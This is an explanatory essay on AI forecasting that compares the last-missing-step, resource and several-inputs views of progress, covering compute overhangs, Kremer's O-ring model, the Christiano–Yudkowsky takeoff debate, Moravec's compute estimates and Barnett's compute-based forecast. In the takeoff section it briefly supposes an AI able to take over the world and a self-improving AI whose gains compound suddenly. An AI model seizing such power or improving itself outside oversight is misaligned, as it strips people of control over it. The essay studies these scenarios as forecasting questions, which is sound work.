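# Missing steps, surplus resources and S-curves in forecasts of AI progress

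## What S-curves, rate-limiting steps and overhangs are

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, so a plot of their progress over time forms an S-curve. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what keeps a technology on the flat early part of the curve. Some point to a hard problem that nobody has solved yet, called the rate-limiting step. Others point to a physical resource that is still too scarce or too expensive, which for AI usually means computer chips. Forecasters use the word "overhang" when progress on one has outpaced progress on the other, for instance when the world has more chips than anyone knows how to use well. Which explanation a forecaster accepts affects how soon and how suddenly they expect powerful AI to arrive.

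In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) claimed that when a law or a war halts a technology, progress afterwards does not usually speed up to recover the lost ground, so nobody should expect this of AI by default. In a December 2023 exchange under the post, which also appeared on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter claimed that the rate-limiting step is the more basic idea. On this view, a technology can't be built until the last of several hard problems is solved, and everything else it needs accumulates unused in the meantime.

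Heninger and the commenter disagreed partly about history and partly because of loose vocabulary. Heninger replied that his subject was a pause imposed by regulators, and that a series of S-curves can look like a pause and recovery but has a different mechanism. The commenter accepted the correction but still held that surplus inputs are an ordinary part of how technology develops, whatever the obstacle.

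### Two kinds of S-curve

A performance S-curve plots how good a technology is, such as the top speed of an aircraft or the rating of a chess program, against time or effort. An adoption S-curve plots how many people or firms use the technology. The usual formula for both is the logistic function:

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the time at which the curve reaches half of $L$, and $k$ sets the steepness. For example, a score with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 10 and $k = 0.5$ is about 0.7 in year 0, 4.7 in year 4, 27 in year 8, 73 in year 12, 95 in year 16 and 99 in year 20. The score rises by about 4 points in the first four years, 46 between years 8 and 12, and 4 in the last four years.

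Early on, such a curve is almost exponential (growing about 65% a year in this case), and the ceiling hardly affects it. A second technology with nearly the same score in year 0, the same $k$ and a ceiling of 1,000 would score 5.0 in year 4, against 4.7 for the first, and 91 in year 10, against 50. Somebody who fits a curve in year 4 therefore learns very little about where it will level off.

The formula also doesn't explain what causes the curve. The curve grows at the rate $kP(1 - P/L)$, which is proportional to both the current level and the share of the ceiling still left. This makes sense for adoption, because users persuade non-users and each year there are fewer non-users to persuade. Performance has no obvious equivalent of this persuasion. In the 2023 exchange, the commenter first attributed S-curves to investment that arrives once a solution is in sight, while Heninger attributed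 them to engineers working a new design through to its limits. The commenter then admitted to having switched between curves of performance and curves of market size.

### Slow stages and scarce ingredients

Chemists call the slowest stage of a multi-stage reaction the "rate-limiting step". A bottling line works similarly. If the washer handles 100 bottles an hour, the filler 30 and the capper 80, then 30 bottles an hour leave the factory, and every hour another 70 clean, empty ones pile up in front of the filler. A faster washer would only make the pile grow faster. A filler that handled 60 bottles an hour would double the output, but one that handled 200 would raise it only to 80, because the capper would then be the slowest machine.

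The limiting reagent, also from chemistry, is the ingredient that runs out first. Two molecules of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make two of water, so ten molecules of hydrogen and three of oxygen yield six of water, with four of hydrogen left over. The bottling line can fill any number of bottles given enough time, but the leftover hydrogen can't become water without more oxygen, however long one waits.

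People who argue about AI tend to confuse these ideas. A missing algorithm is like a slow stage, because researchers have to find it before they can move on, but they only have to find it once. Chips are more like an ingredient, because training a model uses a definite amount of chip time and training a larger model uses more. "Compute is the rate-limiting step" might mean that companies build chips slowly or that they have too few for the model they want to train, and these two claims need different evidence.

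Economists have a term that covers both cases. A binding constraint is a limit whose loosening would raise output now, while loosening any other limit would not. The filler is one and the oxygen is another. Slack is the unused part of an input that is not the binding constraint, such as the four leftover units of hydrogen. The mathematics of optimisation ties the two together. Let $s_i$ be the slack in input $i$, and let $\lambda_i$ be its shadow price, meaning the extra output that one more unit of it would bring. At the highest attainable output, for every input,

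$$s_i \lambda_i = 0.$$

Oxygen has no slack and a shadow price of two, because one more unit of it makes two more units of water. Hydrogen has a slack of four, so its shadow price is zero. Adding more of an input that is already in surplus does not increase output for now.

### Four prerequisites and a twenty-year wait

Suppose a product works only when all four of its prerequisites are ready, and they become ready in years 1, 4, 9 and 20. The product first works in year 20. By then the first prerequisite has been idle for 19 years, the second for 16 and the third for 11.

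An observer in year 12 could correctly say that there was an overhang of each of the first three inputs, because the fourth was missing. An overhang in one input means that something else is limiting progress. If AI has an overhang of chips, then chips are not currently what holds it back.

This inference does not show what the missing prerequisite is or when it will arrive. In year 12, the three idle prerequisites would look the same whether the fourth were due in year 13 or year 60. A long idle period also does not show how fast the product will improve once it works.

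The dates also don't show whether the teams worked at the same time or one after another. If all four started in year 0, only the slowest affected the delivery date, and the third could have finished in half the time without bringing the product forward. If each team had to wait for the one before it, the steps took 1, 3, 5 and 11 years, and halving the third would have delivered the product in the middle of year 18 instead of at the end of year 20. Chemical stages follow one another in this way. The commenter's picture of technology is closer to teams working at the same time, with people solving the separate problems for unrelated reasons. The term "rate-limiting step", borrowed from chemistry, therefore fits a little awkwardly.

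All of this assumes that the missing thing has no substitute, but it often has at least a partial one. A builder, for example, can make up for a weak material by using more of it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a firm uses when their relative price changes by one per cent.) At zero, as with hydrogen and oxygen, a surplus of one can't replace any of the other. Between zero and 1, a surplus helps somewhat, but the scarce input still caps output. Above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for almost any shortage of the other, so the idea that everything waits for one missing piece mostly stops applying.

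### What people mean by an overhang in AI

An overhang is a stock of some input that is larger than current methods or rules allow people to use. In AI the input is usually computing power, called compute. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run, the long calculation in which a model learns from data, in floating-point operations (FLOP). They often measure a company's or country's compute in chips. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute through better methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a laboratory with ten times last year's compute and methods that need a third as much compute for the same performance has thirty times the effective compute.

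"Compute overhang" has no settled meaning. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reports asking some friends what the closely related "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. He advises writers to define the term each time or avoid it. One reader listed seven ways they used the term and suspected there were more. Most of the meanings in use fall into four groups, which differ in what is missing.

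**Chips that better algorithms could exploit.** LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* uses the term for cases where the missing piece is a new algorithm that would get far more out of the computers people already own. The most common answer among Stein-Perlman's friends was a stronger version, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware only matters relative to the methods of a particular time. A reader suggested asking instead whether one or a few easily found insights would let someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work) with much less compute than the largest training runs to date. That version is meaningful, but nobody can measure it directly because it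 depends on how hard it is to find ideas that no one has had yet.

The same reader treated overhang before and after AGI as separate questions. The first is whether a sufficient algorithm is found while training runs are still well below the largest attainable size. The second is how much more intelligence better algorithms could get from the compute that produced the first AGI. If the first AGI used inefficient methods and nearly all the available chips, there would be little overhang of the first kind and a great deal of the second.

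Stein-Perlman preferred to define overhang in terms of **training runs that a laboratory could quickly enlarge**. Later the same year, his *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, defined it as the extent to which leading laboratories could rapidly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules let them, mainly by using more compute for training. He suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If a law capped training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP while a laboratory had the means for a useful run of $10^{28}$, the missing input would be permission, and the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

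The word "useful" matters in that example because Stein-Perlman expected a laboratory to do better with a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP if it had completed one of $10^{27}$ a year before, though he did not know how much better. A count of idle chips can therefore overstate how far a laboratory could jump. The world's total supply of chips is an even poorer guide, because a forecast depends on how much compute one developer is using and how much it could use.

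An external pause is a halt in progress caused by something outside the technology, such as a law or a war. An internal pause is caused by difficulties with the technology itself. Catch-up growth is faster-than-usual progress after a pause, which moves the technology back towards its earlier trend. Heninger looked for catch-up growth only after external pauses, because he thought a technology that had merely become harder to improve was a poor analogy for AI policy.

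**Enough chips to run many copies of a trained model.** Training a large model takes far more hardware than running it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that a copy could run on about eight. If so, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies. The reader also argued that the gap widens as models grow, because a model three times as large takes roughly nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run. Once a model is trained, its owner may therefore have many copies at work almost immediately. The LessWrong entry also includes this possibility, which helps explain why people confuse it with the first sense. But there could be enough chips to run many copies even if no important algorithm remained undiscovered.

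**Abilities that users have not yet put to use.** People often call this a "capability overhang". The idle stock is what an available model can already do. An accountant who has a model correct the spelling in her letters, when it could also find the errors in her ledgers, leaves some of these abilities unused. Users lack either knowledge of what the model can do or a way of working that makes room for it. When users catch up, the change appears on the adoption S-curve, even if the performance S-curve does not move.

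A claim about one of these stocks does not carry over to another. Lifting a cap on training runs would not help the accountant, and teaching every accountant to use today's models would not produce a better algorithm.

### Three views of what sets the date

The 2023 commenter held what may be called the last-step view, that a technology stalls until somebody solves the last of several hard problems, while the other inputs go unused. On the rival resource view, one key input sets the date (engine power for flight, compute for AI), and the missing ideas follow soon after that input becomes plentiful. On the several-inputs view, progress depends on chips, ideas and other things, each of which can partly make up for a lack of the others. The LessWrong post *against argument from overhang risk*, which discusses whether a pause would be dangerous, stresses multiple inputs in this way.

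If the number of chips available to AI researchers doubled overnight and nothing else changed, someone who holds the last-step view, and thinks an idea is missing, would expect more idle chips and little else. Someone who holds the resource view would forecast an earlier date, because researchers with more compute try more things and find the missing methods sooner. Someone who holds the several-inputs view would expect progress to speed up, but by less than the doubling might suggest, and by very little if the elasticity of substitution is low.

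The first two views differ mainly on whether ideas arrive on their own schedule or follow the hardware. Both can explain the same record of a long stall and a sudden success, so the order of events is weak evidence unless one also knows what the inventors were waiting for. The several-inputs view depends on an estimate of how far more compute can replace research effort or data. Heninger and the people he was answering also disagreed about whether an input that keeps growing through an external pause produces catch-up growth afterwards, or whether the experience, investment and skilled people lost during the pause hold progress to its old rate or below it.

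## The view that the last unsolved step sets the pace

The commenter who defended this view in 2023 meant it as an account of technology in general, with AI as one case. The argument goes like this:

1. A useful technology depends on solutions to several separate problems.
2. Each solution is worth little without the others, so nobody puts much money into the whole while one is missing.
3. Once somebody solves the last problem, or looks close to solving it, the whole becomes worth building and investment pours in.
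4. Further work brings smaller and smaller improvements, until the technology meets a harder set of problems and has to wait again.

The early solutions go unused until the last step is solved. Such a surplus is sometimes called an overhang, though the commenter joked that nobody bothers to say this about the aluminium for flying cars.

Few people would deny that a technology depends on solving several problems, or that improvements get harder to find. The disputed claim is that solving only some of these problems is worth little. If a machine with one part missing still does something people will pay for, someone will build, sell and improve it. When the missing part arrives, it will improve an existing product instead of starting an industry.

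### The steam engine before Watt

The commenter's main example was the steam engine. By the commenter's account, the Greek philosopher Archytas made a toy version about 2,500 years ago, and people forgot about it. Over the following centuries the world grew richer and more populous. Scholars gained the printing press, shared Latin as a common language, and developed calculus, physics and better recipes for iron and steel. James Watt and his contemporaries solved the last remaining problem only after these advances, and this set off the Industrial Revolution.

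Archytas supposedly made a wooden bird that flew, but nobody knows whether it used steam. The first clearly described steam device is a spinning ball in the writings of Hero of Alexandria, some four centuries later.

The end of the story is a bigger problem for the argument. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712, and mine owners paid for hundreds of Newcomen engines before Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776.

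Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Every stroke therefore cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of fuel. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engine needed roughly a quarter to a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine for the same work.

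Coal mines could tolerate the wasted fuel because they burned coal on the spot, including small coal that was hard to sell. The tin and copper mines of Cornwall had to ship their coal in, and they became Watt's best early customers. An engine without a separate condenser was therefore inefficient but still useful to some buyers. In the early 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency through better proportions and workmanship, without any new principle.

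The condenser was not clearly the last step, either. Watt thought of it in 1765, but he could not get an accurate enough cylinder until John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the mid-1770s. Factories had little use for the engine until the 1780s, when Watt adapted it to turn a wheel, and locomotives needed high-pressure steam, which came after 1800. The last step depends on the engine's purpose: pumping out a coal mine, pumping where coal is expensive, driving a mill or pulling a train. Investment was also slow, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830.

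The commenter's second version of the argument, made after Heninger's correction, fits this history better. It keeps the idea of a threshold, but each use of a technology has its own. Once the technology is barely good enough for somebody, its first users give its makers the experience to improve it and cut its cost. More uses then become worthwhile, and the cycle repeats until the technology can't be improved further or runs out of customers.

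### Multiplying the steps together

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer took the name for *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), a model of products that one bad step can ruin. Kremer wanted to explain differences in wages and in national wealth, but the core of his model also suits the last-step view. Without its terms for capital and the number of workers, it is

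$$Y = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where $V$ is the value of a perfect product and $q_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value that survives step $i$.

If nineteen of a product's twenty steps go right 99% of the time and the other only 5% of the time, the whole product works $0.99^{19} \times 0.05$, or about 4.13%, of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% lifts this to 82%. Perfecting one of the other steps instead gives 4.17%, a relative gain of about 1%, and perfecting all nineteen gives only 5%.

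How much fixing the weak step helps still depends on how reliable the other steps are. If each of them worked only 90% of the time, the fix would raise the product from 0.7% to 13%, instead of from 4% to 82%. The commenter did not know whether a larger surplus of the other inputs leads to faster change once the obstacle is gone. In Kremer's model it at least leads to a larger change, because the last part adds more when the other parts are better.

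However, the formula doesn't imply a sudden change. Output is proportional to the reliability of the weak step, so raising that reliability from 5% to 10% doubles the product's success rate. If reaching 99% takes ten years of steady work, the product improves steadily for ten years. Output jumps only if the weak step's reliability jumps. Doubling any $q$ would double the output, so the conclusion also relies on the other steps having almost no room left to improve, as when they already stand at 0.99.

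In Kremer's model, a step with a quality of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty and leave the others perfect, or it might take 5% off the value of every product. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases because it uses averages, but the difference often matters to customers. Nobody would ride in a lift that fell once in every twenty trips, while plenty of people would use a dictation program that got one word in twenty slightly wrong. The last-step view is more plausible for products like the lift.

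Some totals are sums of their parts rather than products. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* describes a hypothetical world economy that is the sum of 100 equally important components. Doubling one of them adds only 1% to the total, even if the change looks dramatic within that industry. The essay contrasts this with flight and nuclear weapons, which came from insights into fairly simple physics, and notes that neither the world economy nor the capabilities of computers has ever jumped as sharply as the performance of aircraft did. For AI, then, it matters whether a missing ability undermines all the others or only leaves one kind of work undone.

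### What AI might be missing

Several well-known people in AI argued in 2025 that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack something that more computing power alone won't supply, but they disagreed about what was missing.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) that models lack continual learning. An employee gets better at a job over months of practice and correction, whereas a model mostly starts each session where it started the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and leave written notes for the next. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal model that predicts how the physical world will respond to an action. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start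 a company to build one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to data efficiency in a November 2025 interview with Patel. People learn from far fewer examples than models do, and they apply what they learn to new situations more reliably.

Andrej Karpathy, another member of OpenAI's founding team, gave Patel a longer list of shortcomings in October 2025. He said models were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, used computers badly and did not retain what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade. He also said, based on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. His account resembles a version of Kremer's chain in which many steps are mediocre but none is especially bad.

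These people also disagreed about what would follow. In June 2025 Patel expected a large jump in the value of AI once somebody solved continual learning, because copies of a model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. Sutskever likewise thought a system able to learn any job could bring very rapid economic growth. Karpathy expected AI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies already have, and LeCun has long said human-level AI will arrive gradually, not as a single event.

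Within six months, Patel changed his mind about how good the first version of continual learning would be, though he still believed it was the missing piece. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. GPT-3 showed that ability in 2020, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel now expected a limited form of continual learning within about a year and a human level of it five to ten years after that, so he did not expect the first company to solve the problem to gain a large lead over its competitors.

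### Whether a nearly complete system is nearly as good

People in AI safety have argued about this for years under the name "secret sauce", meaning one big insight that makes general intelligence possible. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes this from a "missing gear", a small design change that makes the other parts work together. Either could be the last step. A missing gear seems more likely to surprise people, since nobody would notice that only a small change remained. The wiki also points out that a secret sauce need not cause a jump. If researchers found it early, when computers were too slow to run it cheaply, progress would then follow improvements in hardware.

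The best-known objection to the secret-sauce idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before any extremely capable system exists, a slightly worse one will already have changed the world. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that a system without some important part is usually poor but usable, so people build it, profit from it and look for ways around the gap. If generality is what makes AI valuable, for example, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get a crude form of generality early. When the missing part arrives, it has to compete with these workarounds.

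Christiano also argued that if somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains why investment might smooth out such a threshold. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired at 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. The speed of guns might jump, but buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts doesn't know how well this theory holds in practice, but it seems to fit nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

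The gunmakers in this example know what they are aiming for and can reach it by spending more. When the missing step is an unknown idea, nobody knows what to spend the money on, so the argument is weaker in the cases that interest people who hold the last-step view.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about sudden advances in AI for decades, went through Christiano's essay line by line in 2021. In their published discussion, he objects that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights does not have 95% of the final system's intelligence, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their successful plane. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's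 best Go players, added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor pile is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows until something stops it. Starting from a million neutrons, the first pile has about 45 after 10,000 generations and the second has about 22 billion, although their multiplication rates differ by only 0.2 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improves itself could behave like this, so the mediocre self-improver that Christiano expects first might precede the great one by only a month or an hour. This applies only if the improvements feed back strongly enough to compound. AI Impacts found no strong reason to expect that, since feedback loops are common and very few come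 to dominate the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about chimpanzees, which have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected them for building things, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. The commenter's own evidence is also relevant. *Homo erectus* made almost the same stone tools for over a million years, and technology took off within roughly the last hundred thousand, while brains stayed the same size or shrank. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could do a huge range of new things, so such designs exist. That seems right, but it doesn't show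 that engineers deliberately looking for useful systems would skip the intermediate designs.

Christiano also said that the more people have worked in an area, the surer you can be that doing much better there will take a lot of work. On this reasoning, people could overlook a decisive idea that takes little work in a tiny field with little money, such as aviation in 1900, but are less likely to have overlooked one in an industry the size of AI.

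*Foom and Doom 1*, an Alignment Forum post that defends the possibility of a sudden leap, reasonably asks gradualists what they think is slow to fix. They often argue that if some ingredient were an easy source of huge gains, developers would already have used it, and something else would be limiting progress. But they can't say this about every ingredient, because progress will only be smooth if something is slow to fix. They could answer that there is a very long list of small problems, as Karpathy more or less does, but this needs evidence, just as the claim that one idea is missing does.

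The two sides are closer than they sound. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, the kind of sudden transition Yudkowsky expects.

### What first versions are like

Both sides in this debate argued largely from favourite examples. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns in a larger set of technologies that AI Impacts had studied.

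The first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed completely after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save its first patient. Korzekwa attributes this to inventors sacrificing everything else to make something work at all. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 while his competitors were working on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

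Progress then tends to speed up. The speed of Atlantic crossings doubled over roughly 300 years of sail, again in about 50 years of steam, and then twice in less than 40 years of flight. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented. Computer hardware is an exception. It improved at a very even pace through several changes in technology.

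These findings support part of the last-step view, because solving the last problem seems to start a period of fast improvement. But they count against the idea that it delivers a finished technology. The telegraph cable and the laser were nearly useless at first, even though they already contained the crucial new idea. Bitcoin, one of Yudkowsky's examples, had no market price for most of its first year. If AI's missing piece were found, people might therefore have some time to notice, though perhaps not much, since surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months.

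Nuclear weapons were useful from the start. The Manhattan Project had very little fissile material and needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa infers that a multi-billion-dollar state effort might likewise make even the first version of an important AI capability dangerous. The same could be true of a private laboratory that spends as much.

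Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one. Arc lamps and explosive flashes preceded the laser, and two other nitrogen-fixing processes preceded the Haber process, which made cheap fertiliser possible. This supports Christiano less than it appears to, because an arc lamp is a different device that does some of the same work as a laser, not an incomplete laser. The pattern suggests that the results people care about often improve before a breakthrough, even when there was no partly working version of the breakthrough itself. It may also mean very little, as Korzekwa admits, because almost everything was speeding up in the centuries he studied.

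He did not test any of this statistically. He mostly studied technologies that people had nominated as possible sudden jumps, and he gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. In a separate search, AI Impacts had confirmed only about five jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

His remaining pattern is that experts usually disagreed about what would work until something did. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected Maiman's design to succeed, and confusion about penicillin's properties delayed the drug by about ten years. If AI follows the same course, LeCun, Karpathy and Sutskever could disagree about the missing piece as much one year before somebody finds it as twenty years before.

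## The view that resources set the date

People who hold the resource view think one measurable resource determines the decade in which a technology arrives, and ingenuity determines only who gets there first. They can therefore forecast AI without knowing which idea it is missing. They estimate how much compute a machine would need to match a person, find the year in which that much becomes affordable, and add a few years for working out the details.

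If resources set the date, even very clever people will fail while the resource is below some level, and somebody will find the remaining ideas fairly soon once it is above that level. Someone who holds the last-step view can accept the first claim, because compute may be one of the things the technology needs, and would dispute only the second.

### A million-fold shortage

Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, estimated that human vision carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this figure tenfold for vision, since a program need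 not apply every operation to the whole image, but still put the gap for whole nervous systems at about a million. He thought engineers could close that gap within a decade.

Moravec compared AI research with flight. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers learn to refine wings after they have flown some bad aeroplanes. AI researchers, he argued, were instead looking for methods that needed little compute, which might not exist. With more compute, they could run rival methods and see which worked.

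His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which is among McCarthy's computer files and presumably his own, points out that, by Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were all he lacked, he should have been able to demonstrate vision in slow motion.

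That is a good objection to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. It is weaker against his point about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each image can't try many methods. McCarthy also concedes that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase, but he doubts that even a billion-fold increase would be enough with the ideas of 1976.

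Moravec later found some historical evidence for his view. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reports that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) for the whole period. Funding was tight, so laboratories kept old machines or bought cheaper ones. From 1990 the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess programs, whose prestige had always attracted the largest computers, kept improving even between 1960 and 1990.

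This is better evidence than a plot of progress against the calendar, because compute for AI did not grow for thirty years. If ideas had arrived regardless of compute, this lack of growth should not have mattered much. However, tight budgets may have slowed research in other ways, and chess suits fast computers unusually well.

Moravec's own forecasts slipped. In 1974 he thought that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, which a programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could supply in about ten years. By 1998 he had raised the requirement to 100 trillion, by comparing the retina with vision programs that did similar work and scaling up by brain volume. He expected cheap machines that powerful in the 2020s. The hardware forecast was roughly right, since a graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 could do more than 100 trillion low-precision operations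 a second. But nobody has built the humanlike robot he expected such a computer to run.

### Which methods win when compute gets cheaper

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) makes a related argument from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and general methods that could use far more compute eventually did better. Sutton thinks two kinds of method keep improving as compute grows: search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program from data or experience.

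He blames the length of research projects. If the price of compute halves every two years, a dollar buys only about twice as much compute at the end of a two-year project, so building in human knowledge may well be worth the effort. After twenty years, a dollar buys about a thousand times as much, and the built-in knowledge mostly gets in the way.

Sutton's lesson is more useful for predicting which methods will win than when they will win. Computers beat the best Go players about twenty years after they beat the best chess player, and Sutton credits the Go win to learning from self-play as well as search. Vision networks still rely on convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image and which someone had to invent. His examples also come from fields where scale had already succeeded by 2019. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reasonably asks which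 other problems resemble them closely enough for the lesson to apply.

### Turning compute into a date

Matthew Barnett turned the resource view into an explicit forecast in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He names three inputs to modern AI (compute, data and algorithms) and argues that compute matters most.

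Barnett argued that data is not the limit because developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training data at about the same rate, so a run with 100 times the compute uses a model ten times as large and only about ten times the data. This doesn't settle the matter, because companies can't increase the supply of internet text the way they can manufacture more chips. Barnett also relied on an estimate that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030, and on the possibility that models could generate training data themselves.

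Algorithms are harder for Barnett to dismiss. In chess engines and several other kinds of software, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. He considers three sources for these improvements: pure theory, ideas that pay off only on large computers, and ideas that researchers find by running many experiments. If theory were the main source, it would be a coincidence that algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates. The other two sources depend on hardware, so he infers that compute probably drives much of the progress in algorithms as well. He calls this inference speculative, and a critic suggested that some outside cause might drive progress in both hardware and algorithms.

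The forecast then depends on four numbers: the compute required to train a transformative AI, and the growth rates of spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Barnett counted AI as transformative if, for instance, it raised world output by 30% in a year. His estimate of the training requirement centred on $10^{32}$ FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, an error of that size would move the date by six years.

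After allowing for regulation, war and mistakes in the model, Barnett put the single most likely year for transformative AI at 2029, but gave only a 47% chance of it arriving before 2043. So he did not get a precise date from the resource view, mainly because the compute required depends on the methods available, and nobody knows how good those methods have to be.

Barnett also asked what would happen if the software for human-level AI appeared overnight. He estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could perform about $10^{22}$ operations a second. If matching one human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, that hardware could run about ten million AI workers, compared with a human labour force of about three billion. On these assumptions, hardware would have limited the effect of a sudden insight in 2023 almost immediately. This usefully corrects the last-step view, because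 even if an idea arrives last, the stock of chips limits how much it can do at first.

### How compute might replace insight

The resource view needs a reason to think the missing ideas will come soon after the compute. Daniel Kokotajlo gives two in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Researchers can use compute to search for designs automatically. They can also build larger systems and train them for longer, which makes the design problem easier by allowing cruder solutions to work.

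Searching for a design suits AI because an AI design is a program, and researchers can often test it without building anything physical. Somebody with a thousand times the compute needed to train one brain-sized network could train a thousand different ones and keep the best. But a critic pointed out that this helps only if the right design is among the thousand. A company with a printer that could place every atom exactly, but no idea how to build a tiny robot that copies itself, would probably fail in all of its thousand attempts.

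Kokotajlo thinks making the problem easier is the more important of the two. He argues that more designs work when power is plentiful, so inventors find one sooner. He doesn't claim that scaling up a bad design makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. As an example of a design that plentiful power would make workable, Kokotajlo described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, which could fly crudely with good enough engines. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep the craft upright, so it still had a control problem that extra power did not solve.

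He uses these arguments against the common claim that human-level AI is far away because brains have some property that machines lack. He argues that evolution would have made brains complicated and efficient even if a simple network ten times as large could do the same work, because a brain that size would use too much energy and make birth too difficult. So critics have to show both that AI needs the property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough compute.

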